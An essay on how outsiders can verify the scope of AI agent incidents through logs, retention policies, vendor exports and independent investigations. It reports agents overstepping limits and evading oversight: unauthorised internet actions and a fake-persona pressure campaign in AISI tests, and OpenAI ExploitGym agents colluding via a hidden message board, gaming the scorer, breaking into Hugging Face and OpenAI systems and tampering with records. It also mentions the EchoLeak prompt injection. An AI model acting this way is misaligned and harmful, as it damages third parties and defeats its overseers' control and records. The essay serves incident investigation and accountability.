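# Independent access to AI agents' records: how outsiders can verify the scope of an incident

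## What an agent's records contain and what verifying an incident's scope means

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. It can search files, run code, send email or fill in forms, often without anyone approving each step, so an agent that goes wrong can do damage in places its user never looked at. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm.

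After an incident, outsiders want to know how far it went. The developer (the company that builds the model and often runs it on its own servers) usually holds the best evidence, but it also has reasons to prefer a finding that the incident was small. Customers (organisations that use an agent in their own work under a contract) and affected parties (people and organisations whose systems or data the agent touched, with or without a contract) may want to check the developer's account. Whether they can depends first on what records exist.

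### What a run leaves behind

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a run of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment into one text, the prompt. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as open a file or send a web request. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. One request can set off hundreds of calls, but the user may see little more than a closing line saying the job is done, so the conversation on the screen is a poor record of what happened.

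Each pass can leave a record of the instruction, the chain of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons before acting), the tool call and the result. The call contains the tool's name and the exact arguments, and the result carries the same identifier as the call. In Codex, the chain of thought reaches the user's machine as a readable summary beside an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so the user does not get the raw text (neither summarised nor edited). OpenTelemetry, a project that maintains common formats for software logs, uses much the same layout in its sample record, which contains a question about the weather in Paris, a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the argument, and the tool's reply. The instructions, reasoning, calls and results of one run, in order, make up its trace, which some writers call a transcript.

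Two other records are often kept outside the trace. The computers an agent accesses keep their own system logs, which can show, for instance, which account read which file and when. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company running the agent and the company providing a tool can both keep logs. The logs of the company running the agent may be better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's may be better for understanding the impact of the tool itself.

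A decision log records the rule, approval and stated reason behind an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. Suppose a policy check had blocked the first draft of the email and a person had then approved a reworded version. An auditor who sees only the query and the sent email cannot tell whether the agent got around a block. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log rejected plans as well as the actions that went ahead.

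Take an invented case. A payroll company holds files on 10,000 employees of its client firms and gives a vendor's agent an account that can open any of them. The vendor built the model and runs it, so the vendor is the developer here and the payroll company is the customer. The agent's job is to correct tax codes. In March the payroll company's staff discover that it has been opening the files of people whose tax codes nobody had queried. The vendor looks into the matter and reports that the agent opened 200 files. One run might have left these entries:

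| Time | Record | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Instruction | Vendor's agent software | Correct the tax codes of the 12 employees in ticket 881 |
| 09:14:05 | Chain of thought | The model | The ticket gives surnames only, so I will open every file with a matching surname |
| 09:14:06 | Tool call | Vendor's agent software | open_files, surname = "Khan" |
| 09:14:06 | Decision log | Vendor's permission check | Allowed under rule 4 (agent may read employee files); no human approval required |
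| 09:14:07 | System log | Payroll company's file server | Account agent-01 read 31 files, with the number of each |
| 09:14:08 | Result | Vendor's agent software | 31 files returned |

Ticket 881 lists one person called Khan. The agent needed one file but opened 31, and the entries give the reason and the rule that allowed it. But only the file server's log identifies the 31 files. Without that log, an investigator would know that the agent had read employee files but not whose they were. Nian and colleagues similarly distinguish an action that appears in a record from one that somebody can reconstruct from it. Their example is a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

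More of the record can be lost in long runs. Bolin explains that when the prompt grows too big, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. Anyone who saves only the final prompt then loses the early calls.

### What "200" claims

The scope of an incident has four parts: which agents acted, over what period, on which systems and data, and whom the incident affected. The vendor's figure answers part of the third. It doesn't show whether a second agent used the same account, or whether the count starts on the day the staff noticed or the day the vendor switched the agent on. It also doesn't show how many people the incident affected, since a payroll file may hold a spouse's bank details as well as the employee's. Counting agents can be hard too. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved many agents at once, and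 an agent can also start copies of itself to share a task. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for detecting when an agent had copied itself were lacking.

The 10,000 files the agent could have read are its exposure, which is different from the incident's scope. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for tools, and recommends that incident reports list both the tools an agent had available and the ones it used. Settings and permissions can show which tools were available, but only a record of the run can show which were used. If no such record survives, the payroll company has to decide whom to warn based only on the 10,000 files the agent could have read.

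Scope is also separate from cause. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three kinds: system factors such as training data or standing instructions, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and what they call cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which hidden instructions in an email could extract private data. From public information they could establish that the assistant's filters had failed, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. Knowing that would explain the flaw but would not show how much data, if any, an attacker had taken. The two inquiries still help each other. If a particular model version caused the trouble at the payroll company, every other run of that version is worth checking.

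An examiner can establish how many files the agent opened without deciding whether to blame the vendor that wrote a permissive rule, the payroll company that granted an account with access to everything, or the clerk who filed a ticket without staff numbers. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, likewise separate a verdict on whether an agent's actions met a stated policy from a finding about anyone's intent or legal responsibility.

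Verifying the vendor's figure of 200 openings means testing it against evidence that would look different if the figure were wrong, rather than accepting it because the vendor reported it. Even an honest vendor will report a faulty number if its log is faulty. If the agent's software failed to log some openings, a month with 200 openings and a month with 900 could leave the same log. Zhao and colleagues prove the general point with two histories that leave identical records, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. No reliable rule based only on those records can return "supported" or "contradicted", since either verdict would be wrong in one of the histories, so the correct verdict is "undecidable".

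A claim also has to be definite enough to test. Zhao and colleagues ask for four things to be specified before anyone reads a record: the policy at issue, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Their example takes a firm's statement that a person approves every external email and narrows it to emails with attachments that one agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy. The payroll claim needs the same precision and might read: "From 1 to 31 March, agents using account agent-01 opened the files of exactly 200 different employees, where a file counts as opened if the server returned any part of its contents." Without the definition of "opened", both sides could read the same log correctly and still disagree, for example if a search result displayed a salary and the vendor did not count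 search results.

### What investigators need

Chan and colleagues assess three ways to make agents' activity visible to outsiders. Agent identifiers tell other parties that they are dealing with an agent. Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or stops what looks wrong. Activity logs record inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what happened and who was responsible. Monitoring does not require storing anything, so a company can truthfully report that it monitors its agents closely and still have no record to show afterwards. Some logs hold only summaries, or only actions above a certain importance, and a log that omits routine file reads could not be used to count 200 of them.

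Ezell and colleagues extend this idea by listing the categories of information an investigator would want. For each category, they separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep for investigators who ask. Much of the retained material is sensitive, so parts of a report may need to be redacted before others see it.

| Category | In the incident report | Retained for investigators |
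|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including reasoning, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training and design documents and a change log for each version; in serious cases, access to the system itself to re-run the incident |
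| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, their versions, and what they let it do and reach | What the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

They drew up the list to find causes, so the relative importance of its items changes somewhat when the aim is to establish scope. For the payroll company, the activity logs and the tool information matter most. The logs can show which agents were involved and over what period, and the tool information can show which files were involved. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts about incidents in which someone attacks or compromises an agent, add items that bear more directly on scope. They want a record of all the data an agent read and every change it wrote, the chain of people and agents through which a task passed, and the messages agents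 sent one another. An examiner with a record of that chain could find the second agent that the vendor's count may have missed.

These lists are proposals, and neither paper tests its list against the full records of an incident. Ezell and colleagues had only public information about EchoLeak. Companies may also be unable to keep some of the items expected of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that a company deploying an agent may be unable to monitor all user inputs, and that agents' existing memory systems may not support an investigation.

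### Five premises

An outsider can accept "200" only if five things are true.

1. Somebody made a record of the file openings and kept it. If the agent's software never logged them, or the retention period (the time a company keeps a record before deleting it) ran out in April, then 200 is an estimate, however precise it sounds.
2. The examiner can see the record and report on it. A vendor might show a summary chart and withhold the log. It might equally show the whole log to an expert whose contract forbids her to publish a different number.
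3. The record has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it since it was made. Otherwise a log with 200 entries may be a log of 500 from which someone removed 300.
4. The record has completeness, meaning that it covers everything relevant to the incident. A perfectly genuine log of one agent's work is silent about a second agent that opened 700 more files.
5. The examiner reads the record correctly. In the run above, one tool call opened 31 files. Someone who counted 200 tool calls and reported 200 files could be wrong by a factor of 31, which would put the true figure at 6,200.

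If a premise fails, the number may still be right, but the outsider no longer has grounds for believing it. Strong evidence for one premise doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. If an examiner is 90% confident of each of the five premises and treats them as independent, her confidence that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real premises are unlikely to be independent, since a vendor willing to alter a log would probably also withhold one, so the figure is only a rough guide to how quickly doubt accumulates.

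Disproving the vendor's claim takes much less evidence. One authentic log entry from the agent's account for a 201st employee's file, dated within the stated period, refutes it even if half the log is missing. Zhao and colleagues find the same asymmetry in claims that an agent always followed a policy. One established violation contradicts such a claim, while supporting it requires evidence that every relevant action was captured.

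### Who is asking

An examiner is anyone outside a company who checks its account of an incident. The four main kinds use the same log to answer different questions. The payroll company's expert needs the file numbers of everything the agent opened, because the company has to decide which employees to tell. An auditor checks whether the vendor's statement, as worded, matches the evidence under a rule both sides agreed on beforehand. A researcher wants to know why the agent opened every file under a surname and whether it would do so again. An authority, such as a data protection regulator, wants to know whether anyone broke a rule and whether it should step in.

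They therefore need different degrees of access. Chan and colleagues distinguish records by detail (aggregated, stripped of identities, or identifiable) and by quantity (all of them, those matching an approved search, or named records on request with reasons given). They argue that each party should get the least access that serves its legitimate purpose. The researcher could publish a sound account of the agent's behaviour using the chain of thought with every name blacked out, but the payroll company needs the names to know which 200 employees to write to.

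## Which records customers can get for themselves

The payroll company can't check the vendor's figure of 200 unless somebody recorded the file openings and still has the record. A single request from an agent passes through several organisations' computers, and each organisation may log it for its own purposes and delete the log on its own schedule. The vendor may have lost a record that the payroll company still holds, or the other way round.

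### One request, five possible records

At 09:14:06, for example, the agent asked for every file under the surname Khan. The vendor's agent software passed the request to a tool server, a program that translates an agent's requests into commands another system understands. The payroll company's file server then sent 31 files back across the company's network, and their contents reached the model's servers in the next prompt.

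| Place | Who controls the record | What it may hold about the Khan request | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's servers | Vendor | The prompt, the chain of thought, the tool call and, in the next prompt, the contents of the files | Anything that happened on the file server and never came back to the model |
| Agent software | Vendor, or the customer if it runs the software itself | The call, the permission check and the result | File openings by another program using the same account |
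| Tool server | Vendor, payroll company or a third company | The query it received and the files it passed back | Why the agent wanted the files, or what it did with them next |
| File server | Payroll company | The account, the time and the number of each of the 31 files | Which agent or instruction lay behind a shared account |
| Network | Payroll company | The time, size and destination of the transfer | Which files it contained, if the connection was encrypted |

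The file server's log is the best of the five for counting files, and the payroll company controls it. But many file servers record only sign-ins and changes, not every read, unless an administrator turns on read logging. If nobody did, the company has to ask the vendor.

Yet another company may hold the records. Many vendors rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of building one, and the payroll company then has no contract with the business that runs the model's servers. The developer provides exports to the account holder, which here is the vendor.

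### What OpenAI and Anthropic let customers export

The records an account holder can get depend a good deal on how its staff sign in. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Compliance API offers customers on the Claude Enterprise plan an activity feed of events such as sign-ins, new chats and changed settings. The feed records who did what and when, but not the text of prompts and replies. Account owners can also download a spreadsheet of events from the past 180 days. Anthropic noted in September 2026 that the spreadsheet also omits the titles and contents of chats, so neither record would show a search for "Khan".

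The session transcripts contain much more. They cover products such as Claude Code, a programming agent, and Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* (as of November 2026) lists their contents as the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and the tool calls with their results. A payroll company with such a transcript could see the surname search and, in principle, the text of all 31 files.

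How much an export contains depends on its settings. Anthropic cuts each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more, up to about a million. If each employee's file took up 1,000 bytes and the tool returned all 31 as one piece of text, the default export would contain about ten of them. A careful reader would notice the cut because Anthropic marks it, but a script that only counted names would miss it.

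The transcripts never include the chain of thought or the definitions of the tools, and for sessions on users' own machines they also leave out the standing instructions. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have all of this. Without it, the payroll company could see that the agent searched by surname but not that it did so because the ticket gave no staff numbers. Bolin explained that OpenAI's Codex gives users a readable summary of the reasoning instead. Neither developer's customers therefore get the raw reasoning through these routes.

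Anthropic also cautions that transcripts of sessions on a user's machine show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". Suppose the agent wrote a script that opened 900 files, added up the salaries in them and printed only the total. The transcript would contain the script and the total. An examiner could work out from the script which files it was meant to open, but only the file server would have a record of which ones it actually opened.

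The export leaves out Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so a customer that buys Claude that way has to rely on its own logs and whatever the cloud company records for it. The export also leaves out software that connects to Claude with an API key, a password that lets one program use another company's service. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* (October 2026) confirms that customers cannot retrieve any message text for that kind of use. A customer that wrote the agent software can log every prompt and tool call itself, because the software handles them all, but if it did not log them, it has no other source for them.

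OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In December 2025 it added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use to the records that business customers can download. *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs*, an independent guide by Vaughan (2026), reported in May that these covered Codex only when staff signed in through ChatGPT, and that OpenAI kept activity logs for 30 days. For customers who connect their own software, OpenAI keeps misuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its documentation of November 2026. It separately stores the data some features need to work, such as a customer's stored data in the agents service, which stays until someone deletes it.

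Retention periods differ so much that two customers with the same agent could have access to quite different records a few months after an incident. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* (November 2026) lists most of the company's retention periods.

| Record | Does it contain tool calls and results? | How long the developer keeps it | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: activity feed | No | 6 years | November 2026 |
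| Anthropic: transcripts of sessions on users' machines | Yes, as text | 6 years by default, or the period the customer has set; 30 days for customers set up to handle US health records | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud | Yes, as text | No fixed period; gone once someone deletes the session | November 2026 |
| Vaughan, on OpenAI: activity logs | Not stated | 30 days | May 2026 |
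| OpenAI: responses stored for customers' own software | Depends on what the software sends | At least 30 days by default | November 2026 |

### How a record disappears

Thirty days is a short time to keep logs if nobody notices an incident right away. Suppose the payroll company's staff raise the alarm on 31 March, and the company takes two weeks to work out whom to ask and for what. By 14 April, a 30-day log goes back only to 15 March, so the records from the first half of March, the month in question, are gone.

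Switching on recording after an incident doesn't recover earlier activity either, because Anthropic records activity only from the day a customer first enables the Compliance API. Transcripts for Cowork and Claude Code are also recent. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* described them as a beta feature in a version from August 2026. A customer can lengthen its retention period after an incident, but that does not restore anything that has already expired. Shortening the period hides older material immediately.

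Expiry can also mislead someone trying to establish when an incident began. For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic applies the retention period to each exchange with the model separately, and lists the session's start as the time of the earliest exchange it still holds. Once the exchanges before 15 March have expired, a session that began on 1 March appears to have begun on 15 March. The transcript opens with a notice that earlier material has expired, but the list of sessions shows only the later date.

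Responding to an incident can also destroy evidence. Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works inside Slack, an office messaging service. When a customer disconnects its Slack workspace, a natural first step if an agent there is misbehaving, Anthropic deletes the transcripts. It advises customers to export them first.

Customers may be unable to tell afterwards whether a record was deleted or never existed. If a customer asks for the record of a session on a user's machine and Anthropic has none to return, the error message is the same whether the session never took place, belongs to another organisation, has expired or ran under a zero-retention agreement. Individual messages can be marked "not captured", but Anthropic explains that this does not prove it stored nothing, because it also uses the label for content that its policies withhold from the export. The lists do not include a total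 count, so the customer has to keep its own note of how many records it downloaded and when. The payroll company could not treat an empty result as evidence that the agent did nothing.

### Zero retention

Some customers pay for the developer to keep no record. In a zero-retention agreement, the developer agrees not to keep prompts or replies once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company's staff cannot review the content. A payroll company has good reason to want this, because its agent's prompts are full of salaries and bank details, which the developer cannot leak if it keeps no copy.

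But the deleted copy would also have shown what the agent read and what it did next. Anthropic's export omits zero-retention sessions on users' machines. If the agent software kept no log of its own, the record of the model's side of the Khan request is gone soon after the model replies, and no audit clause or court order can recover it. I think customers often consider the benefits of deletion when they sign, but not the loss of evidence.

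OpenAI's documentation of November 2026 lists services, including its agents service, that may still store data when a customer has zero retention switched on. A customer using one of these services may have evidence it assumed did not exist, and should check before concluding that the record is lost.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether they could offer zero-retention terms for their strongest models. Anthropic required business customers of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to accept 30 days' retention. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic argued that it could not otherwise detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI responded with Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and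 severity of an alert. The prompts and replies stay on storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds.

Anthropic then dropped the requirement, as CX Today reported at the start of September in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. But Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 among the models with a 30-day minimum "by default", so customers need to check which terms apply to their own accounts.

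Both developers were trying to catch misuse, but OpenAI's design also happens to help customers investigate incidents. By November 2026 OpenAI required customers who combine zero retention with the new system to set up their own storage, so they now hold material that previously would not have been kept. If the account belongs to the vendor, though, the payroll company is no better off, because the vendor decides whether to show it the material.

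### Logging standards and what they leave optional

A customer can collect its own log while the agent works, so that it doesn't depend on how long the developer keeps records. Claude Code and Cowork can both send events in OpenTelemetry's format to a server that the customer runs, and the customer decides how long to keep them. Anthropic stated in August 2026 that Cowork sends nothing until an administrator enters the server's address. In Claude Code, administrators can apply the settings to all users at once, and the software ignores any settings in a project's own files that would redirect the log.

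By default, the stream contains less than a transcript. It includes shortened tool inputs, but for results it gives only facts such as the size and whether the call succeeded. The Khan search might appear as a successful call that returned 31,000 bytes, with no indication of whose files the data came from. Claude Code has an optional setting that captures the contents of results up to a size limit.

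These defaults follow the standard fairly closely. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give common names to things like the model, the operation and the tool, so that an examiner can read logs from different products in the same way. As of late 2025, the conventions made capturing messages, tool-call arguments and results opt-in. That protects private data, but two products can both follow the conventions and leave very different evidence, with only one of them recording the 31 file numbers.

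The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, requires even less. Its June 2025 specification allows a tool server to send log messages to the agent software, but the server's author decides whether to send them and what they contain. The specification recommends but does not require that agent software log tool use for audit, and it sets no retention period. According to OpenAI's documentation, data sent to such a server falls under the retention policy of whoever operates it. If a third company ran the payroll agent's tool server, that company would have decided whether to keep its record of the Khan search for an hour or a year.

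### What an organisation can count when it runs the agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had almost none of these problems when its own tests went wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes cybersecurity exercises in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

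AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI could produce these figures because it had started every run and held every transcript. It knew the total was 122 without asking anybody, and after the alarm it searched the full set with software and had experts read the results. Knowing the totals also makes it possible to compare models. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of the 43 runs it took part in (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). A customer that hears only of "19 actions" from a vendor cannot tell whether they came from 20 runs or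 20,000.

The misbehaviour began on 25 July. AISI held the transcripts but did not find the problem until 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and it has since begun checking earlier tests for similar behaviour. A network log might likewise give the payroll company its first sign of trouble, even though it could not identify the files.

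The figure of 19 also depends on how AISI divided up what happened. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so another investigator could describe the same transcripts as a handful of incidents. AISI's evidence is weaker for events beyond its own machines. It reports finding no resulting real-world harm, but the people who received the agents' messages know more about that than AISI does. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents left there and notify users. AISI produced the count from its own tests, and it planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

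### What the payroll company can settle alone

The payroll company ran the file server, though not the agent. If that server logged every read in March, the company can count the different employees whose files agent-01 opened and compare the result with 200. It doesn't need the vendor's log for this, and its own is arguably better evidence. It can then check whether those files also hold details of a spouse or child, and whether the account's permissions would have let the agent reach all 10,000.

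The customer cannot tell from the same log which agents used the account, because two agents signed in as agent-01 look like one. Giving each agent its own account would solve this for future incidents at little cost, provided the vendor ensures that each agent uses only its own.

The file server has no record of what happened after the files left it, such as whether the agent copied a salary into an email sent from the vendor's servers or saved it in a memory that later runs could read. The payroll company also can't see whether the same fault led the agent to open files at the vendor's other customers. Only the vendor, or somebody with access to its records, can answer those questions.

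The employees are in an even weaker position because they run neither the agent nor the file server. They will learn that their files were among the 200 only if the payroll company or the vendor tells them.

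## What outside investigators are allowed to see and say

Suppose the payroll company can't settle everything from its own file server and sends an expert to the vendor. Her findings will depend on her access, meaning the records, staff and systems the vendor lets her examine. How far others can rely on them also depends on her independence, meaning her freedom to choose the questions, reach her own conclusions and publish them without the vendor's consent. An examiner can have one without the other. For example, a reporter may be free to publish whatever she likes but have seen only a press release.

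### Seven levels of access

Companies tend to grant access in pieces. The table lists seven, roughly from least to most access, and what the expert could learn from each about the vendor's figure of 200 files.

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's summary | What exactly the vendor claims, and whether that fits the payroll company's own records | Whether the claim is true |
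| Extracts the vendor selects | That particular openings happened, which gives a minimum | Whether there were more |
| Full traces, read at the vendor's offices | What each agent in the set opened, in what order and on whose instruction | What agents outside the set did |
| The right to request more data | Leads from the first set, such as a second account or activity in February | Whether the vendor's staff searched properly |
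| Direct queries of the vendor's storage | Which agents opened payroll files and when, across everything the vendor kept | Anything the vendor never logged or has deleted |
| Staff interviews | How the vendor put its data together, and which other systems hold records | The count itself, unless a record backs up what staff remember |
| Use of the model | Whether the agent tends to search too widely, which suggests other runs to check | What it did in March |

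Being able to query data directly, instead of requesting it, matters most for establishing scope. If the expert asks for every trace that mentions agent-01 and receives 40, she doesn't know whether the vendor's staff searched the archived logs as well as the current ones. If she can run the search herself, she can first test it on an event she already knows happened, such as the Khan request at 09:14:06. If the search misses that event, she knows not to trust an empty result. She can also follow a suspicion without telling the vendor what it is.

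The order is only rough. An hour with an engineer who mentions a second log may reveal more than a thousand traces. Use of the model comes last because companies guard it closely, but it reveals little about scope. A model may act differently each time it runs, so a re-run can show what it tends to do but not what it did in the incident. Anthropic found this with an internal research model that broke into other organisations' systems during a 2026 security test. In the incident, the model stopped after identifying the systems as real. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same trace, it usually carried on attacking, so an investigator with only the re-runs would have got the history wrong.

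### The attack on Hugging Face and the terms of the investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what went wrong when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym in July 2026. ExploitGym is a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the exercises were impossible, which its designers had not intended. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but some of them discovered that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, many of them to work out how to fool the program that scored their answers. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. About 700 agents then took part in an attack that broke into Hugging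 Face's servers, apparently to look for clues about the scoring. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The Decoder's July article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They could study the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, where they stayed until ten each night, according to a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express.

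Inside the building, OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and they interviewed nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked, including a much larger set of transcripts for the third visit. They therefore had the third, fourth and sixth kinds of access in the table but not the fifth.

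The investigators also could not use the main model involved, an unreleased one they call HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That precaution is defensible, since the model had just helped to attack another company, but outsiders had tested unreleased models before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models, according to The Decoder. The investigators could still count HPIM's agents from the transcripts, but they could not test why the model behaved as it did.

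The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

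OpenAI asked for the last one and also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from the last seven of those 18 days.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, which it estimated were worth roughly $400,000. It needed the credits because three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days without AI help.

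The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. According to a statement at the front, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

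### What fell outside the terms

Wijk and colleagues are open about how much they had no mandate to examine:

- the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which OpenAI dates back to May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face
- the extent of the security breach
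- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked
- whether OpenAI's separate report on the incident was accurate

Several of these exclusions bear directly on the incident's scope. The investigators could establish a good deal about which agents acted and what they did within the agreed dates, but the terms did not require them to identify everything the agents had reached or everyone they had affected. The Decoder reported in July that, by OpenAI's account, the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Verifying that number was not part of METR's or Redwood's job.

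The investigators' report lists the terms that OpenAI used to search for relevant transcripts, but leaves some out because they mentioned outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. There may be good reasons for protecting those names, but a company that ran one of those services couldn't learn from the report that it should check its own logs.

Whether the chosen dates cover the whole incident depends on how the incident is defined. OpenAI said it ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support. That date makes sense if the incident was the attack on Hugging Face, but if it was agents escaping OpenAI's control, the period ends before the incident did, because by 19 July agents had administrator permissions on a cluster of OpenAI's computers.

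The start date is harder to check. OpenAI told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, but under the terms, they could not confirm that there was no earlier case. In the payroll example, the vendor would be asking an expert to count openings "since the problem began on 1 March" without letting her check the February logs.

### The dispute over independence

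Some of the sharpest criticism came from Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. He told the New York Times, in the story carried by The Indian Express, that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the cause. OpenAI's separate 38-page report touched on the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report. Readers therefore have a detailed outside account of about a week, and a thinner account of the rest from the company under investigation.

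Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, objected to the secrecy. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, although the companies behind them also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison is good evidence that trade secrets don't make outside examination impossible. It is less helpful for working out how to get a reluctant company to agree, because regulators in those industries can require access. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, believed that the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants reporting to be mandatory.

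OpenAI had influence over the report beyond its right to redact. It commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. It provided the credits and decided how fast the investigators could run its models. It will also decide whether to invite anyone after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew their report might give developers a reason not to bring in outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

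I think these terms meant the investigation was not independent in the ordinary sense of the word, but that doesn't make its findings wrong. The report contains plenty that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, including evidence that agents had tampered with some of the records. It also departs from the early explanation of the attack, reported by The Decoder in July, that the agents' goal was to steal the test's answers. The investigators concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand the scoring. OpenAI's influence seems more likely to have softened the emphasis than to have produced a false number. But readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they have to take the investigators' word for this.

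OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. A spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use the lessons to better support future independent investigations. The investigators described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and said the company's willingness to share broader data had greatly strengthened the report.

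The return visits are the best evidence for OpenAI's side, but they also show how fragile the arrangement was. Cotra told the New York Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had held the team to the two days originally planned, the investigators could not have insisted on more, and the public would have a much poorer account.

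### What METR had asked for, and what Anthropic agreed to

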